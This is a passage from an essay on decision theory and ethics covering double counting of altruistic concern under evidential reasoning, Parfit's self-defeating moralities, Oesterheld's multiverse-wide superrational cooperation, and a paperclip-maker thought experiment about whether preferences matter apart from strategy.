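If each cares about the other's whole utility, including the other's concern for her, this adds no harmful double count. Suppose her utility is her payoff plus *a* times his utility, and his is the reverse. Solving the two equations gives her utility as (her payoff + *a* × his payoff)/(1 − *a*²). As long as *a* is below 1, she ranks everything as she would if her utility were just her payoff + *a* × his payoff.

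The formula does not apply to a causal reasoner, who ignores *r*, or to games in which the cost of helping depends on what the other player does. It also assumes that the person the agent helps is the one who may help her. If she helps a friend, and the correlated choice belongs to a stranger whose costs do not matter to her, the simple sum is correct. Also, *r* may depend on *a*. If she knows that she would help out of affection anyway, her helping is little evidence of what a selfish player will do, so her concern can lower the correlation.

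Counting twice becomes a real danger when one reason stands in for the other. By Hamilton's rule, helping a full sibling spreads a gene only if the ratio of cost to benefit, *c*/*b*, is below 1/2. Suppose selection has produced this behaviour by making a sister give her brother's welfare half the weight of her own. If she then starts to reason evidentially and sees a correlation of 1/2 between her choices and his, she will help whenever *c*/*b* is below 0.8. That is too much help by the standard of reproductive success, but it is not a mistake by her own standard, since she does care about her brother, wherever the concern came from.

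But an observer who saw her help at every cost below 8 and overlooked the correlation would wrongly infer a concern weight of 0.8. If he then advised her to combine that weight with the evidential rule, she would help at costs up to 1.3/1.4, or about 0.93, of the benefit. He would have counted the correlation twice, once in her values and once in her rule. So Ngo's worry applies mainly to people who infer values from cooperative behaviour and then add reasons to cooperate.

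### When each parent puts his own child first

Concern does not always make cooperation easier. Parfit describes two parents who can't communicate. Each can either save his own child from some harm or save the other's child from a greater one. If both put their own children first, as most people think parents should, both children suffer the greater harm. In the most extreme version, each parent has four children in danger of dying, and can save one of his own or three of the other's. If both parents act out of love for their own children, they save two children in total, when they could have saved six by each saving the other's.

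This is a donation game in which the payoffs go to the children. Neither parent is selfish, and each does the best he can for his own child. But because their shared moral view gives them different aims, each achieves his aim less well if both follow the view than if neither does. Parfit calls such a view directly collectively self-defeating.

One remedy is to give both parents the same aim. If they cared equally about all the children, the conflict would disappear. Parfit shows that a shared aim can't be self-defeating in this way. If people's acts together produce the best outcome by a common standard, nobody could have done better by that standard. But a shared aim doesn't guarantee the best outcome, because two people can settle on an inferior combination that neither can improve alone, as in Hi-Lo.

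The other remedy keeps the aims and changes the rule. Parfit proposes that when giving priority to our own children defeats its own purpose, we should all ideally do what better achieves everyone's aims. Since some people won't comply, he adds that each parent should contribute if he expects at least *k* contributors, where *k* is the smallest number whose joint effort leaves their own children better off than if nobody had contributed.

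Suppose ten fishing families share a lake. When a family limits its catch, its own children lose 4, but the children of every family, including its own, gain 1. If all ten families limit their catch, each family's children gain 10 − 4 = 6. But whatever the others do, a family's children get 3 more if it fishes freely. If five families limit their catch, their children gain 5 − 4 = 1, and if only four do, their children gain nothing, so *k* is 5.

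A causal reasoner who cares about other people's children limits her catch only if −3 + 9*a* is positive, which means she must value each of the other families' children more than a third as much as her own. An evidential reasoner who cares only about her own children limits hers only if the correlation between her choice and the other families' choices is more than 1/3. Parfit's rule requires neither this concern for others nor this correlation. Under the rule, someone who is certain that exactly six others will limit their catch whatever she does should join them, whereas the evidential reasoner would not limit hers.

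Parfit thinks that being self-defeating counts against common-sense morality but not against the theory that each person should pursue his own interests. As Rabinowicz (2016) explains, the theory of self-interest is meant only for individuals. Morality, in Parfit's view, has to tell us how we should all act, so it must work when everybody follows it. A parent could reply that the priority he gives his child is just something he values, not part of a code for everyone. He would then regard the dilemma as a misfortune, as an egoist does. Even if Parfit is right, his revision tells the parent what to do without telling him to love his child less, so the parent can still hope that his own child does best.

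### A compromise with distant strangers

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, asks what a change of decision rule would mean if the universe is very large. Many cosmological theories imply that it contains far more civilisations than we could observe or affect. Some of their inhabitants probably think about problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma much as we do. If our choices are correlated with theirs, serving their values makes it more likely that they serve ours. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality.

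Suppose someone wants only to reduce suffering and lives where little suffering is left. She can advance her own aim by 1 unit, or she can advance the aims of people elsewhere, who value art, science and flourishing societies, by 100 units. In a distant world, an art lover has all the art she could want but is surrounded by misery that she could easily relieve. Neither will ever learn what the other did. If they reason alike, each still does better by helping the other's cause.

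Oesterheld works out an idealised case with *n* agents whose choices match perfectly. Each can produce *b*<sub>own</sub> units for her own values, or *b*<sub>other</sub> units for each of *k* agents chosen at random. If she helps, they all do. She has a *k*/*n* chance of being among the people whom any one agent helps, and there are *n* such agents, so she can expect *k* × *b*<sub>other</sub>. She should help if

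*k* × *b*<sub>other</sub> > *b*<sub>own</sub>.

When *k* is 1, she should serve a stranger's values instead of her own whenever she can do even slightly more for them. The number of other agents who refuse to cooperate makes no difference in this calculation.

He concludes that all cooperators should maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions. Suppose instead that two of them each count the other's values at half weight, and each can gain either 10 for their own values or 15 for the other's. Each compares 10 with 7.5 and chooses the 10, though both would have gained 15 if each had helped the other. Treutlein (2023) shows in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* that cooperators must maximise the same weighted sum to reach an outcome where nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off.

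The decision rule has now changed what the agent works for, since the woman who cares only about suffering may spend her life promoting art. Oesterheld still thinks that values and choice are independent. He imagines twenty sadists playing a donation game for hours of torture instead of money. If their choices are correlated, they should cooperate under the superrational rule, which increases the total amount of torture. The rule helps them get more of what they want without improving their values. He compares someone who adopts the compromise to an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who behaves like a devout Catholic because her neighbours punish anyone who doesn't.

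If the compromise is only a means, the woman who wants to reduce suffering will not be glad to hear that great art has appeared by accident on a distant planet. She might be glad to hear that somebody made it to serve a stranger's values, since this suggests others are helping her cause too.

### Who belongs to the compromise, and with what weight

An agent who cares only about her own experiences gains nothing from what happens in places that can't affect her, so the argument gives her no reason to join the compromise. It also gives members no reason to help anyone who doesn't reason superrationally, which excludes young children, animals and the many philosophers who would take both of Newcomb's boxes. Oesterheld says that he and presumably most others care about all of them anyway, so he doesn't offer the compromise as a complete morality.

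It is also unclear how many people reason this way. When Hofstadter tried such a game on twenty friends and colleagues, fourteen defected. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky found that 3% of players cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma when they knew that the other player had defected, 16% when they knew that the other player had cooperated, and 37% when they knew neither. Evidential reasoning would explain why ignorance made people more cooperative, though psychologists usually attribute it to irrationality. Oesterheld leans towards thinking that people have no strong intuitions of this kind, and that those who take the argument seriously are therefore not strongly correlated with the average person.

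Even people who accept the argument may not be in similar enough positions for their choices to match. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a discussion of the proposal by the research institute Center on Long-Term Risk, warns against "superrationalizing", which means following a different rule from the one you think you are following. People with popular aims may decide that a rough rule of serving the majority is good enough, and expect everyone else to do the same. But they settled for the rough rule because it favours them. People with unusual aims don't have that reason, so they won't make the same choice.

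The commentary also argues that a wider compromise is not always better. A member who serves three hundred sets of values instead of three gets a smaller share of each partner's effort, and everyone spends more time working out what the others want. The commentary recommends concentrating on values one knows well. This is sensible for people with limited time, but it favours aims that are common on Earth over the alien ones the original argument was supposed to include.

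The weights raise the usual difficulties about comparing utilities. Oesterheld prefers weights that give everyone equal expected gains. Treutlein argues against relying on a way of rescaling utilities and suggests the Nash bargaining solution as a point on which cooperators might converge. Oesterheld uses an example of two cake lovers to illustrate a further question, whether the weights should change as people learn more. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Tomorrow each can send one cake to himself or 1.2 cakes to the other, but they don't yet know the flavour.

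Suppose the two flavours are equally likely and each person values a cake of his less-liked flavour at 1. If each keeps his own cake, each expects 1.5. If they wait to learn the flavour and then choose weights that treat them equally, they exchange cakes and each expects 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8. If they agree today to maximise the plain sum, whoever likes the flavour gets all 2.2 cakes, worth 4.4 to him, so each expects 2.2. Agreeing today gives both the highest expected value, but if the cakes turn out to be vanilla, the strawberry lover gets nothing.

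Oesterheld thinks that they should stick to today's agreement, much as the updateless agent pays after seeing heads. The Center on Long-Term Risk commentary expresses doubt, because most people already have a rough idea of whether such an agreement would favour their values. Someone who commits because she expects to gain can't assume that those who expect to lose will also commit.

### Paperclip-makers in a box

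Oesterheld's argument bears on an exchange between Garrabrant and the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni. Garrabrant had described utilitarians as wanting to satisfy everyone's goals. DiGiovanni objected that most of them instead want people to fare well. He doubted that, game-theoretic reasons aside, many would feel obliged to make paperclips in a world where 99.99% of agents were paperclip-makers. Garrabrant agreed that he had meant only utilitarians who care about preferences, but he wasn't sure that setting game-theoretic reasons aside was well defined.

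DiGiovanni answered by comparing two worlds. In the first, the paperclip-makers feel nothing but have as much bargaining power as everyone else. In the second, there are just as many of them and they also feel nothing, but they are all confined to a box. He said that on many plausible views, we have a reason to make paperclips only in the first world, if in either. If the paperclip-makers were very sad about the shortage of paperclips, he would care about that even if they were in the box.

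For a causal reasoner, this comparison does what DiGiovanni wanted. The box removes the paperclip-makers' power to help or harm her, so any remaining reason must come from her values. The comparison does less for a superrational reasoner. Oesterheld describes a man named Luca who cares only about conscious experience and believes that no computation can be conscious. Luca thinks that some universes consist entirely of computation, and that their inhabitants reason about cooperation as he does but feel nothing. They can do nothing for him. According to Oesterheld, Luca still has a reason to serve their aims, because doing so makes it more likely that agents he can't help will serve his aims.

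Paperclip-makers in a box are in the same position as the beings Luca imagines. If they reason superrationally, the box doesn't remove every strategic reason to make paperclips, so Garrabrant was right that DiGiovanni's phrase needed more explanation. But DiGiovanni can repair the example by specifying that the paperclip-makers in the box never reason superrationally. Cooperators can agree to ignore such agents without fearing that they will be ignored for the same reason.

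A simpler repair is to use a case in which nobody has a choice. Suppose a volcano on an uninhabited planet produces a heap of paperclips, and nobody could have caused or prevented it. We can ask whether this makes the world better because it gives the paperclip-makers what they want. Someone who thinks that satisfied preferences are good in themselves will say yes, and someone who values only experience will say no. Neither answer depends on strategy, so the distinction that Garrabrant doubted is clear enough in this case. The test could mislead us about an agent who has rewritten her own utility function to honour a compromise, since she would now welcome the paperclips for their own sake, so we would need to know why she had rewritten it.

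### Three ways of keeping accounts

A person who cares about others and has reasons to cooperate with them could proceed in at least three ways. She could put all her concern into her utility function and let her decision rule add whatever cooperation it recommends, as in the formula for the donation game. She could adopt a single policy that all the parties agree on, and add no further concern of her own. Or she could treat the two groups differently, serving the aims of those who can reciprocate and the welfare of those who can't.

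| Procedure | Animals | Future people | Strangers with alien aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put concern in the utility function and let the rule add cooperation | She gives their welfare whatever weight she thinks right | She gives their welfare whatever weight she thinks right | She serves their aims as far as correlation or exchange makes this worthwhile, and their welfare if they can feel |
| Follow one agreed policy and add nothing | They get what the parties' own values give them | They get what the parties' own values give them, unless the parties agree to represent them | She serves their aims if they are parties |
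| Keep separate accounts | She serves their welfare | She serves their welfare | She serves their aims if they can reciprocate, and otherwise their welfare |

Under the first procedure, correlation can benefit animals even though they make no deals. Suppose a woman has a concern weight of 0.5 for deer and for other people, and her choices have a correlation of 0.5 with those of another person who can help a different deer. If she helps a deer, she loses *c* and the deer gains *b*, and the other person is also more likely to lose *c* to give the second deer *b*. The correlation raises the limit on *c*/*b* below which she would help from 0.5 to 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. If she gave deer no weight, the limit would be 0, because correlation only multiplies concern she already has.

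Future people gain less from correlation between decisions than one might hope. Oesterheld imagines a long line of players, each of whom can give 5 dollars to the next or keep 2 for himself. A player who doesn't know his position in the line should give, because his predecessor probably reasons as he does. But if everybody knows his position, the first player keeps the money because he has no predecessor, the second then has nothing to gain by giving, and so on down the line. Restraint breaks down in the same way among men who know which of them is strongest. Living people also know roughly what earlier generations did for them. Unless they follow a policy that ignores this knowledge, they will help their descendants mainly because they care about them.

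The second procedure is the most exposed to double counting. If two people agree to maximise the sum of their utilities, and each then adds her own values again out of sincere concern, each counts the other's at half weight, and they are back to keeping 10 when they could have had 15. A subtler problem arises before they agree. Suppose she counts her neighbour's payoff at half the weight of her own, and he cares only about himself. The sum of their utilities is

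(hers + 0.5 × his) + his = hers + 1.5 × his.

If they have 100 dollars to divide and both value money linearly, he gets all of it because she cares about his payoff and he doesn't care about hers. If they care about each other equally, the distortion disappears, since each payoff then counts 1.5 times.

The parties could avoid counting twice by leaving out their concern for one another, because each party's payoff already has its own entry in the sum. But they shouldn't leave out their concern for animals, which have no other entry. If ten people each give a deer's welfare a weight of 0.1, it counts as much as one person's welfare. The deer's suffering doesn't count at all if nobody cares about it.

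With separate accounts, the deer would not lose out for lacking influence among the parties. Ngo's own view is close to this, but he values the welfare of capable people as well as their agency, so the accounts overlap again. A neighbour's dry house is both part of his welfare and one of his goals, so it could be counted in both. Limiting the welfare account to those who can't reciprocate removes the overlap, but people then move between accounts as their power changes. An infant would lose her claim to protection from her own foolish wishes when she became able to bargain, which seems right. A paperclip-maker would gain a claim to paperclips when it escaped from the box, but it is hard to see why its escape should make paperclips more worth having. A superrational agent would also draw the line elsewhere, since Luca has reason to serve the aims of some beings who can never repay him.

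The first procedure is the safest against counting twice, because it counts each effect on each person once, with a single weight. But it works only if her concern weights describe what she wants for its own sake. If she inferred them from how readily she helps people, they may already include her reasons to cooperate. She can check by asking how much she would want each person to do well if neither she nor anyone who reasons like her could affect it.
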